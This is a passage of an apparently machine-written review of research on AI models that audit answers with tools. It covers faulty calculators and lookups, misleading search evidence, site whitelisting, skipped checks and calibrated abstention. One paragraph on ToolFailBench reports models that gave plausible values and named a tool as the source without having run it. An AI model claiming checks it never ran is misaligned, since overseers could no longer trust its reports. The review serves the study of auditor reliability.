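| GPT-4 | 86 | 89 | 96 | 97 |
| Command-R | 29 | 42 | 59 | 68 |
| Command-R+ | 60 | 84 | 73 | 78 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 93 | 95 | 95 | 96 |

The warning greatly improved the weaker models' answers but helped less with their accept-or-reject verdicts. Sun and colleagues found that smaller models rejected far more outputs when warned, including correct ones. A warning can therefore lead a model to accept fewer wrong outputs but reject more correct ones. The answering test couldn't detect this because every tool output in it was wrong.

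When the model reasoned step by step in the accept-or-reject task, most of its mistakes were also rejections of correct results. It had usually miscopied a number while reworking the equation, much as the auditor of the paracetamol answer lost the unit.

Models noticed wrong results more often on problems they could solve themselves, and much less often when the answer was above a million. But the larger models also spotted most of the errors on problems they couldn't solve, so an auditor may be able to tell that a tool has failed without knowing the right answer. These models are now old, and GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 already did well on such simple arithmetic.

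### How much harm does a false result do?

In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026) tested newer models in October 2026 on answering school maths problems, not on auditing answers. The calculator returned a wrong number in 15% of calls, usually off by one or two, or with two digits swapped. The prompt didn't mention that the calculator could fail.

Comparing runs that contained a wrong result with runs that didn't probably overstates the harm, because runs with many calls are more likely to contain a fault and may fail for other reasons. With a 15% chance of a fault per call, three calls give a 39% chance of at least one, and fifty calls make one almost certain. For Nemotron-3-ultra, an open model, the comparison suggests that faults reduced accuracy by about 26 points. However, Nemotron often repeated calculations in a loop, and 128 of its 1,000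 runs ended without an answer. Many of those runs would probably have failed even with a perfect calculator, but nearly all the long ones count as runs with a fault.

A small invented example shows how large this bias can be. Suppose the faults do no harm. Out of 1,000 runs, 900 make three calls each, and 95% of those runs give the right answer. The other 100 loop through fifty calls and never answer. About 347 of the short runs and all the looping runs will contain a fault. Accuracy is then 74% in runs with a fault and 95% in runs without one, a gap of 21 points that the faults did not cause.

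Adeniji and colleagues removed this bias by comparing runs according to whether the first calculator call had a fault. First-call faults occur at random, before the run can go well or badly, so difficult problems are equally likely to fall in either group. Nemotron got 87.7% right after a correct first result and 79.3% after a wrong one, a loss of 8.4 points (95% interval 1.9 to 16.3). This loss measures the harm from one wrong result at the start, not the total harm from using an unreliable calculator, because both groups could have more faults later.

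Seven of the eight models lost between 5 and 13 points; Claude Opus 4.8 lost 6.6. The eighth, Llama-3.1-70B, fell from 77.4% to 23.6%.

Researchers studying auditors could easily make the same mistake. An auditor searches more when an answer is hard to check, so its longest audits will contain the most bad pages and probably the most wrong verdicts, even if the pages have no influence on the verdicts. To measure the effect of bad pages, researchers have to assign them at random.

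*Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) tests whether a faulty tool is worse than no tool for agents solving tasks, a comparison missing from the figures above. Reliable tools helped the agents, but persistently misleading results could leave them worse off than similar agents that received no evidence.

### When the model can't redo the work

Running a calculation again is a natural remedy for a suspicious result. Adeniji and colleagues recorded how often models did this on the maths problems and in a second task, where models answered chemistry questions by looking up molecular energies and calculating with them. The table covers wrong calculator results only. The shares used leave out cases where the record doesn't show which value the model relied on:

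| Model | Maths: used the wrong result | Maths: ran it again | Chemistry: used the wrong result | Chemistry: ran it again |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8% | 65% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 3% | 41% | 72% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 63% | 0% | 75% | 0% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 10% | 1% | 23% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4% | 69% | 22% | 0% |

Three of the models often repeated a faulty calculation on the maths problems, and they rarely used the wrong result. No model repeated one on the chemistry problems. This is probably because a model can work out 12 × 7 without the tool and notice a wrong result, but it can't do this with an energy such as −46.2465. The faults also differed between the tasks, so the direction of the difference between maths and chemistry is more certain than its size.

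The table doesn't prove that repeating the calculation protected those models. Mistral-Large-3 almost never repeated a calculation on the maths problems and still used only 10% of the wrong results. It usually continued with a different number without mentioning the discrepancy. In an audit, this would leave a record in which the tool's output and the verdict don't match, and a reader couldn't tell why.

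Wrong lookup results reduced accuracy the most. The lookup tool sometimes returned the energy of another molecule, or a value up to 3% off. Models used the wrong value in 681 of 702 cases, and accuracy fell from 75–86% to 2–4% when the first lookup was wrong. Models repeated the lookup in only 2 of 718 cases, although a repeat would usually have returned the right value because each call failed independently.

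### What changes when the model is an auditor

An answering model in these tests could compare the tool's result only with its own expectations. An auditor also has the answer it is checking, so a false result will often visibly conflict with that answer.

As a made-up example, suppose an auditor checks 100 numerical answers, 20 of them wrong, and always trusts a calculator that returns a random wrong number 15% of the time. The calculator's result will differ from about 12 of the 80 correct answers, and the auditor will flag them. The auditor will still catch almost all of the 20 wrong answers, because a random wrong number seldom matches the writer's wrong number, so random faults mainly cause false alarms.

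If the auditor repeats the calculation after each disagreement and flags an answer only if both results contradict it, the false alarms fall from 12 to about 2. This estimate is calculated rather than measured in an experiment, and it assumes that the second fault is independent of the first. That assumption is false for a mistyped unit or a wrong database entry.

An auditor is more likely to miss an error when the tool and the writer make the same mistake, as in the 660 mg example. This is probably more likely with search than with calculation, because the writer may have learned a false claim from the same kind of web page that the auditor finds.

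Tools may therefore mislead auditors less often than the chemistry results suggest, since a disagreement between the lookup and the specialist's answer could prompt a second lookup. But an auditor that trusts lookups as completely as these models did would skip the second lookup and conclude that the answer is wrong.

### Right answers turned wrong

A tool can also make a model switch from a correct answer to a wrong one. Zhao, Liu and colleagues studied this in *When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning*, using three open models that answered multiple-choice questions and could run Python and search a copy of Wikipedia. They measured the probability each model assigned to each option before and after a tool call.

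They then divided the calls into two groups. In one, the model's initial confidence in the correct option was higher than the average confidence after tool use in comparable cases, so the tool had less to offer than the model already had. The other group contains the remaining calls. The percentages are shares of all the calls in each group:

| Model | Tool had less to offer: right to wrong | Tool had less to offer: wrong to right | Other calls: right to wrong | Other calls: wrong to right |
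| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 15.2% | not given | 0.5% | not given |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 33.0% | 4.3% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 24.5% | 5.9% | 0.1% | 5.4% |

Across both groups, about 12% of Nemotron's tool calls turned a right answer wrong and 2% turned a wrong one right. For Qwen3.5-9B, the shares were about 13% and 6%. Only 2.9% of Qwen3-Coder's calls turned a right answer wrong, and its calls raised the probability of the correct option by an average of 17 percentage points.

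Some of the harm in the first group would appear even if tools affected every question in the same way, because a model that starts very confident has more confidence to lose. To test for this, Zhao and colleagues shuffled the changes in confidence among questions of similar difficulty. For Qwen3-Coder, the probability of the correct option fell from above 50% to below it in 10.2% of the shuffled cases, compared with 15.3% of the real ones. High starting confidence therefore doesn't explain all of the harm, but the raw rates overstate how much of it comes from models trusting the tool too much.

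Zhao and colleagues describe how a model revises its belief with this formula:

new log-odds = (1 − λ) × old log-odds + λ × log-odds suggested by the evidence

Log-odds are the logarithm of the chance that an answer is right divided by the chance that it is wrong, so 0 corresponds to 50%. The weight λ runs from 0, where the model ignores the evidence, to 1, where it uses only the evidence. Suppose a model is 99% sure of a correct answer (log-odds of 4.6), and misleading evidence makes that answer look only 10% likely (−2.2). The model's confidence falls to 77% with λ = 0.5 and to 30% with λ = 0.8, where it may change its answer.

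The researchers prove that under this formula, a model should ignore the evidence if its log-odds for the correct answer are already at least as high as the log-odds expected from the tool's evidence. The proof relies on treating revision as an average. If a model is 99% sure and an independent source makes the same answer look 90% likely, averaging lowers the model's confidence, although the agreement should raise it. The rule also requires knowing which answer is correct, so an auditor couldn't apply it directly.

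These models were answering questions rather than auditing answers, but an auditor that forms a view before it searches can probably also abandon a correct verdict because of weak evidence, much as the physics monitors did after seeing false answers.

### Confident mistakes, and two remedies

Human experts reviewed 240 tool-using runs that had ended in a wrong answer, 80 from each model, and judged 45.4% of them to be confidently wrong. The share was 25.0% for Nemotron, 47.5% for Qwen3-Coder and 63.8% for Qwen3.5-9B. The sample contains only wrong runs, so these figures don't show how often tool use leads to a confident mistake. Some of the runs might also have been wrong without tools.

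In 34.6% of the 240 runs, the tool's evidence contradicted the model's final answer. Better tools wouldn't have fixed those runs. A confident verdict that comes with tool output is therefore weak evidence that an audit is correct.

Zhao and colleagues tested whether a warning helps models resist misleading tool reports. They took misleading claims from runs in which tool use had led Qwen3-Coder to a wrong answer, and presented each claim to the three models as an external tool's report. This changed a correct answer in 49.8% of cases, averaged over the models. When the prompt added that tools can return incorrect results, the share fell to 19.1%. The 49.8% is far above the usual rate because the claims came from cases where a model had already gone wrong. Every claim was also false, so the test couldn't show whether the warning makes models ignore good evidence, as a warning did for the smaller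 models in *Tools Fail*.

Their other remedy, called CASE, compares an attempt that used tools with one that didn't. If the two disagree, CASE picks the attempt in which the model put more of its probability on a single option. Compared with picking at random, this raised accuracy from 53.6% to 57.3% for Qwen3-Coder, from 66.0% to 68.5% for Nemotron and from 44.0% to 46.0% for Qwen3.5-9B.

CASE also did better than always trusting the attempt with tools or always trusting the one without. When Qwen3-Coder's two attempts disagreed, CASE was right 37.7% of the time, while the published figures imply about 30% for the attempt without tools and 27% for the one with them. An auditor could use the same method by producing one verdict from memory and another with tools, though Zhao and colleagues didn't test it on auditing.

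### True but irrelevant

The experts who reviewed the 240 wrong runs also found that the model had treated irrelevant evidence as support for its answer in 24.6% of them. The rate was 36.2% for Nemotron and 35.0% for Qwen3.5-9B, but only 2.5% for Qwen3-Coder.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (Shah, 2026) also tests auditors directly. Shah gave two small models claims to check, each with a fact-checking article from which another model had removed the verdict. She then damaged the articles in various ways. Replacing sentences with random ones from elsewhere did the least harm. Llama 3.1 8B's score on German claims fell only from 70.5% to 66.8% when 40% of the targeted sentences were replaced.

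Random sentences are easy to ignore because they are unrelated to the claim. An auditor is more likely to encounter text that nearly fits, such as the adult dose of the right drug or the loosely related rulings that GPT-4o's legal searches returned. Asking a model separately whether the text settles the claim could plausibly help, since Gemini 1.5 Pro was good at that task, but the model would have to recognise text that only nearly fits.

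### Poor sources that look sound

Altered evidence did far more damage in the same test. Shah changed facts in the sentences most closely related to each claim, so the article still looked relevant. These are the shares of the 190 English claims that Llama 3.1 8B labelled as refuted:

| Evidence | Labelled as refuted |
| --- | --- |
| Original article | 80.0% |
| 40% of the targeted sentences removed | 55.8% |
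| 40% of the targeted sentences altered | 22.1% |
| 70% of the targeted sentences altered | 16.8% |

Of the 190 claims, 181 were false and none were true. These figures are therefore close to catch rates, but the test can't measure how often altered evidence leads an auditor to reject a true claim.

The prompt told the auditor to base its verdict on the evidence, so an auditor that reads the evidence faithfully shouldn't label a claim as refuted if the evidence no longer refutes it. The drop therefore shows how completely such an auditor depends on its source, more than it shows poor reading. Shah didn't include a condition without evidence, so we can't tell whether Llama would have done better from memory.

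Larger models are vulnerable too. In *The Facade of Truth* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026), seven models rated how far they believed false claims, a task close to an auditor's. The models mostly rejected the claims when shown them alone, but fabricated supporting evidence nearly doubled their average belief scores. GPT-5 was also affected. The effect was consistently smaller when another model first assessed whether the evidence seemed designed to deceive and passed on a warning. An auditor given such a warning would also need testing on honest evidence, because the warning might lead it to discount that too.

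### Limiting the search to trusted sites

A simpler remedy is to control which sites the tool can search. Masanneck, Epping and colleagues, in *Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting*, tested this in 2025 with three web assistants from the company Perplexity. The assistants answered 130 neurology questions based on the guidelines of the American Academy of Neurology. They searched either the open web or only the websites of the academy and its journals. Each assistant answered every question four times under each condition, and neurologists graded the answers without knowing which condition had produced them:

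| Assistant | Correct, open web | Correct, restricted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sonar | 60.4% | 78.1% |
| Sonar-Pro | 79.8% | 87.7% |
| Sonar-Reasoning-Pro | 81.2% | 89.0% |

The weakest assistant gained the most from the restriction. For the two stronger assistants, the restriction mainly turned partly inaccurate answers into correct ones and hardly changed the share that were plainly wrong. The weakest assistant's answers also tended to get lower grades when they cited at least one non-professional source, such as a blog or a general health site. The strongest assistant showed no clear effect, perhaps because a stronger model is better at ignoring a poor page.

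The questions came from guidelines that the permitted sites publish, so restricting the search to those sites also made the right page easier to find. This could explain part of the gain even if the open web contained no bad pages. OpenEvidence, a separate assistant that searches medical literature more broadly, got 82.5% right, which suggests that good sources help even when they match the questions less closely. Masanneck and colleagues propose testing the same questions with European guidelines, which would better separate the benefit of good sources from the benefit of a close match.

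The restriction would probably help an auditor check answers on topics the guidelines cover. On other topics, the auditor's searches would return little, and it would have to abstain or rely on memory. An auditor that treats missing support as evidence of an error would flag correct answers about rare diseases or new drugs. A test of restricted search for auditors should therefore include correct answers that the permitted sites don't mention.

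Consulting a second source avoids some of this problem because the auditor can keep searching widely. *Attacks by Content* (2025) recommends that agents compare several sources, judge how trustworthy each one is, and consult earlier fact-checks. This works only if the sources are independent. If three websites copied a dose from the same outdated leaflet, an auditor that counts them as three sources will be more confident in the wrong dose than if it had found only one.

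## Does the auditor use its tools when it should?

An auditor can skip a tool it needs, call one it doesn't need, or pick the wrong one, as in 9 of the 30 failures that Findeis and colleagues reviewed. AuditFlow prevents skipping by requiring its three checkers to run before a verdict. Without such a rule, the auditor decides how much to check, and one recent experiment shows that it can decide badly.

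### An auditor with nine lines to check

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, had Claude Sonnet 5.5 review short financial briefs. Each brief gave the revenue, net income and operating margin of three companies for the quarter ending in June 2026. The companies filed these results after the model's training data ended, so it couldn't check the figures from memory. The model's only tool showed one line of one company's statement at a time, and reading every line took nine lookups.

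Each draft had no error or one seeded error. For example, the wrong figure might come from an earlier period or another company, or have two digits swapped. A program compared the final brief with the filings and counted an error as caught only if the auditor had replaced it with the right figure.

In the first test, Lijo fixed the number of lookups and gave the auditor 25 faulty drafts at each setting:

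| Lookups | Errors caught |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 32% |
| 3 | 48% |
| 9 | 100% |

The first row is the baseline without the tool, and the difference between it and the last row is as large as possible. The test was designed to produce a large difference, because the auditor knew nothing about the figures without the tool and the tool always returned decisive evidence.

The auditor also chose its lookups fairly well. With a single lookup, it chose a line that exposed the error 32% of the time, compared with 15% for a random choice. An error made by copying another company's figure leaves a clue in the draft itself, because the figure appears twice. With at least one lookup, the auditor caught 89% of these errors, compared with 44–67% of the other kinds.

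### When a full check pays

The prompt put a price on checking. Each lookup cost 3 minutes, and an error that reached the client cost 10 hours, or 600 minutes. A full check therefore cost 27 minutes. If a share q of the drafts contain an error, checking nothing costs 600 × q minutes per draft on average, so a full check is cheaper than none when:

600 × q > 27, or q > 4.5%

At an error rate of 2%, for example, checking nothing adds 12 minutes of work per draft, which is too little to justify a full check. At 10%, it adds 60 minutes.

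Lijo then told the auditor the true error rate in 120 reviews and let it choose how much to check. At a 2% error rate, the auditor checked nothing in three quarters of the reviews. At 5%, where checking nothing and checking every line cost nearly the same, it checked every line in 54% of them. At 10% and above, it always checked every line, and no error got through. Overall, it made either no lookups or all nine in 96% of the reviews.

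The auditor followed the rule closely, but the rule compares only the two extremes. Combining the prices with the catch rates from the first test gives a rough cost for the options in between, in minutes per draft:

| Error rate | No lookups | 1 lookup | 3 lookups | 9 lookups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 12 | 11 | 15 | 27 |
| 5% | 30 | 23 | 25 | 27 |
| 10% | 60 | 44 | 40 | 27 |
| 30% | 180 | 125 | 103 | 27 |

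At 2% and 5%, a single well-chosen lookup would have taken the least time, though it saves less than a minute at 2% and about four minutes at 5%. The catch rates come from only 25 drafts each, so differences this small are uncertain.

At a 5% error rate, one lookup is the cheapest option even though it misses about two thirds of the errors, because at these prices finding the rest would cost more than it saves. If an error cost ten times as much, as a wrong drug dose might, a full check would be worth its cost at any error rate above 0.45%.

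### A false track record

The most important test used 40 draft briefs, of which 30% had an error. The auditor reviewed them once with the true error rate in its prompt and once with a false rate of 3%. With the false rate, it made 7.2 fewer lookups per brief, and it made none in 29 of the 40 reviews. A wrong figure remained in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when the prompt gave the true rate.

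The 22.5% is a share of all the briefs, including those without errors. The published counts imply that 12 of the 40 drafts were faulty and that the auditor missed the errors in 9 of them, so its catch rate fell from 100% to 25%. Using the time values in the prompt, the auditor saved about 21 minutes of checking per brief but caused an average of 135 minutes of damage.

Given a rate of 3%, checking nothing was close to correct under the cost rule. The auditor's mistake was trusting that rate, and a warning barely helped. In a third condition, the prompt also included an instruction to treat claims about the track record as unverified. The auditor still made 7.0 fewer lookups than it did with the true rate, and 17.5% of the briefs kept a wrong figure. In 26 of the 40 reviews, it described the 3% rate as unverified and then checked nothing.

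Even slight doubt about the error rate should have changed the auditor's decision. If it had seen a 6% chance that the true rate was 30%, the expected error rate would have been about 4.6%, high enough to justify a full check.

Leaving out the writer's track record may work better than warning the auditor about it. Lijo cites a study of AI code review by Alexopoulos and colleagues, in which removing misleading background information restored the reviewer's ability to find problems. Lijo also ran a separate test in which the auditor had no information about the writer's record, and it checked every line of all 20 drafts.

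In 20 reviews across the three conditions, the auditor looked up a line that exposed the error, and it corrected the error every time. In the other 16, it never looked at such a line, and the error got through. In the formula from the opening section, k was therefore 1 and c was 0. The auditor's own choices determined p, so a better search tool or a better reader would have made no difference.

### Checking work that has no errors

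Thorough checking was wasted in one test. Claude Haiku 5.5 drafted 20 briefs with no seeded errors, and the auditor, Sonnet, checked them all and found nothing to correct. Having Haiku write and Sonnet review cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long as having Sonnet write the briefs alone.

Haiku made no errors of its own in 140 briefs. When a sample of n drafts has no errors, we can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3/n, or 2.1% here. That is under the 4.5% threshold, so a developer could reasonably have skipped the full check at these prices. About 67 error-free drafts would have been enough to justify skipping it, provided someone had checked them and later drafts were similar.

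This is a small study by one independent researcher, who had substantial help from Claude, and it doesn't appear to have been peer reviewed. It tests only one reviewer model, with the costs written into its prompt, and an auditor that has to guess the costs might behave differently. All the errors were planted, because Haiku made none on its own. Still, the effect of the false track record is large for the sample size. The 95% interval for the increase in briefs with a wrong figure is 10 to 35 percentage points.

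### Tools that models skip

Models that answer questions also sometimes skip their tools. In *Look It Up*, Kale (2025) tested GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 288 questions about facts that had changed since their training, such as who currently holds an office. The questions included cues such as "currently", and the models could search up to twice. GPT-5 mini didn't search on 12.5% of the questions and Claude didn't on 9%, and they got all of those wrong.

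But skipped searches explain only some of the errors. GPT-5 mini answered 68% of the questions correctly and Claude 61%, so skipping accounts for about 40% of GPT-5 mini's errors and a quarter of Claude's. The models made the rest after searching, even though Kale had confirmed that a simple Google query returned the answer in the first two results. Scoring may explain a few of these errors, because an answer had to match one of the listed wordings exactly.

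Soni (2026), in *ToolFailBench*, measured skipping in specialist fields. The test has 1,000 tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. Of these, 750 need a tool, and 250 are controls that a model should answer directly. The tools are simulated, and each returns a value that differs from what a model would probably remember, so the answer shows whether the model used the result. These are the rates for 6 of the 19 models:

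| Model | Skipped a needed tool | Ignored the result | Called a tool needlessly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok-4.3 | 11.8% | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 14.2% | 5.5% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.6% | 4.4% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.5% | 5.1% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 24.2% | 11.2% | 77.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.6% | 30.4% | 98.4% |

All 19 models skipped more than a tenth of the needed tool calls, even though the prompt included instructions on when to use a tool. Grok-4.3 had the lowest skip rate. In 18 of the models, skipping a needed call was more common than ignoring a tool's result. Needless calls were rare except in the two Llama models, which called tools on most of the control tasks. Yet both also skipped more than a fifth of the needed calls. Soni counts a call that fails to run as a skip, which may partly explain their skip rates.

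Two other models, which Soni left out of the main comparison, made no valid tool calls on the tasks that needed them, though a software fault may have lost one model's calls. In several cases they still gave a plausible value and named a tool as its source. An auditor could likewise report a check it never ran, so a developer should confirm from the system's log that the check took place rather than rely on the auditor's explanation.

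ToolFailBench always counts the tool's output as correct. It marks a model wrong for rejecting a surprising value, although rejecting such a value was the correct response in the experiments with broken calculators. A low rate of ignored results therefore means that a model follows its tools, which is only good if the tools work.

### Searches that don't help

Always searching is a simple way to avoid skipping needed searches, but it can turn correct answers wrong. In Kale's second set of 783 questions, the facts were older than the models' training data, so the models might already know the answers. Claude searched on 607 of the questions. It had answered 244 of these correctly without search, and searching turned 26 of those answers wrong. On the other 363, searching corrected 246. The paper's tables don't fully agree, so these counts are approximate, but search clearly fixed many more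 answers than it spoiled.

Search also made the models' confidence less reliable. Each model rated its confidence from 0 to 1, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.10 to 0.27 for GPT-5 mini and from 0.14 to 0.26 for Claude. An auditor that becomes more certain after searching, whatever it finds, will be less likely to abstain when it should.

In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) tested nine models with and without search on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. The unanswerable questions were about the future, rested on a false assumption, such as that tigers lay eggs, or lacked necessary details. A correct response to these declined to answer or pointed out the problem. Search raised the models' average accuracy on the answerable questions from 56% to 69%, but lowered the share of correct responses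 to the unanswerable ones from about 54% to 48%.

Most of that fall came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which dropped from 61% to 28%. The other eight fell by an average of 2.5 points, though one improved slightly. Search therefore helped most of the models much more than it hurt them, at least on a test with equal numbers of both kinds of question.

Xie and colleagues raised the limit on searches for o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. Its accuracy on answerable questions levelled off at around seven searches, but its responses to unanswerable questions kept getting worse and the cost kept rising.

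The search results strongly affected how well the models responded. The models responded correctly at least 89% of the time when every relevant document indicated that a question had no answer, but at most 20% of the time when every relevant document seemed to support an answer. Documents indicating that a question has no answer are scarce, because people seldom write pages explaining that something is unknown. An auditor faces the same shortage when an answer makes a claim that nobody can verify, such as an exact success rate for a treatment that no trial has tested.

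Adding examples of when to decline to the models' prompts raised the share of correct responses to unanswerable questions from 50% to 63%, averaged over six models, but lowered accuracy on answerable questions by about two points.

### Searching only when unsure

An auditor could instead search only when it is unsure. Kale simulated this for question-answering models, using the confidence they had stated before searching. Accuracy was highest when the models searched on well below 100% of questions.

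Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, built an auditor on this principle. The same researchers had designed SAGE, which always searches. The new system checks short answers to general-knowledge questions in up to three steps:

1. The auditor judges the answer from memory. If its uncertainty is below a first threshold, the verdict stands.
2. Otherwise, the system searches the web for the original question, and the auditor judges the answer again with the top three results. If its uncertainty is now below a second threshold, the new verdict stands.
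3. Otherwise, the auditor abstains and leaves the answer to a person.

The system measures uncertainty from the probability r that the model assigns to the word "True" when it gives its verdict:

uncertainty = −r ln r − (1 − r) ln(1 − r)

This is highest, at 0.69, when the model is evenly split between "True" and "False", and falls to 0.06 when r is 0.99.

The thresholds come from a calibration set of answers already known to be right or wrong. The user chooses the largest acceptable share of wrong verdicts, say 20%. For each pair of thresholds, a program counts how many verdicts the auditor would give on the calibration set and how many would be wrong. It uses these counts to calculate an upper limit on the error rate with the Clopper–Pearson method, a standard way to put such a limit on a rate measured from a sample. The program keeps the pair only if the limit is at most 20%. Suppose a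 pair yields 500 verdicts, 80 of them wrong. The error rate is 16% and the upper limit is about 19%, so the pair passes. With 90 wrong verdicts, the rate is 18%, but the limit is about 21%, so the pair fails. From the pairs that pass, the program picks the one that gives the most verdicts.

This way of setting thresholds suits an auditor that becomes overconfident after searching. The second threshold depends on how often the auditor's verdicts after a search were wrong, so overconfidence makes the threshold stricter.

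### What the guarantee covers

Badshah and colleagues prove that for any pair of thresholds fixed in advance, there is at least a 95% chance that the true share of wrong verdicts is no higher than the calculated limit. With fixed thresholds, whether the auditor gives a verdict on an answer and whether that verdict is right depend only on that answer. The verdicts therefore behave like independent draws with the same chance of error, as the Clopper–Pearson method requires.

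But the program chooses its pair of thresholds by trying many pairs on the same calibration set and picking the best. This favours pairs that passed partly by luck, so the 95% doesn't strictly apply to the chosen pair. Badshah and colleagues also report a more cautious version that corrects for this. In their tests of the ordinary version, the share of wrong verdicts, averaged over 100 random splits of the data, stayed at or below the target in all 32 combinations of auditor, answering model and question set. Individual splits could still have exceeded the target.

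The guarantee also assumes that future answers resemble the calibration set, so a new subject, answering model or auditor requires a new calibration. Search results must also stay about equally useful. When the researchers repeated the searches for two question sets about three months later, many of the pages had changed, but the share of wrong verdicts remained below the target.

The table shows how often the auditor gave a verdict instead of abstaining. Qwen3-8B is both the auditor and the model that wrote the answers, and the percentages in the headings are the acceptable shares of wrong verdicts:

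| Questions | Memory only, 20% | With search, 20% | With search, 10% | With search, 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 59% | 100% | 63% | 12% |
| PopQA (facts about entities) | 3% | 100% | 87% | 0% |
| NQ-Open (real Google queries) | 7% | 82% | 2% | 0% |
| HotpotQA (several facts) | 5% | 74% | 4% | 0% |

Search greatly increased the number of verdicts at the 20% target. Most of that increase came from the evidence rather than from choosing when to search. With search on every question, this auditor's accuracy rose from 44% to 88% on PopQA and from 71% to 84% on TriviaQA. Always searching would therefore have met the target on both, and searching selectively mainly reduces the number of searches. A larger auditor, Qwen3-14B, judged 45% of the TriviaQA answers from memory at the same target, but on the harder datasets all the auditors relied mostly on search.

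Answers from a stronger model were harder to audit. Search raised the same auditor's accuracy by 3 to 16 points on Llama-3.1-70B's answers, compared with 13 to 44 points on Qwen3-8B's. At the 20% level, the auditor gave a verdict on only 47% of the HotpotQA answers.

A 20% share of wrong verdicts is far too high for drug doses or legal advice, and at 5% these auditors abstained on nearly everything. All four are small models (4 to 14 billion parameters), so a stronger auditor would probably abstain less. But the method needs the probabilities behind each verdict, which aren't available for many commercial models.

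The guarantee also doesn't cover the catch rate. If 10 of 100 answers are wrong and the auditor approves all of them, 10% of its verdicts are wrong, so it meets a 10% target without catching any errors. Someone who needs to find errors would have to set a separate limit on the share of approved answers that are wrong, and a calibration set with few wrong answers would give only a loose limit.

Specialist answers would need their own calibration set, labelled by experts. Badshah and colleagues normally used 1,000 answers. When they used only 200, the share of HotpotQA answers on which the auditor gave a verdict fell from 74% to 55% at the 20% level. Faulty labels can also reduce the number of verdicts. In a test on NQ-Open with Qwen3-14B as the auditor, a model labelled answers by whether they meant the same as the reference answer, and the auditor gave a verdict on 56% of them at the 15%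 level. When the labels required an exact match with the reference wording, which marks correct answers in other words as wrong, the auditor abstained on all of them.
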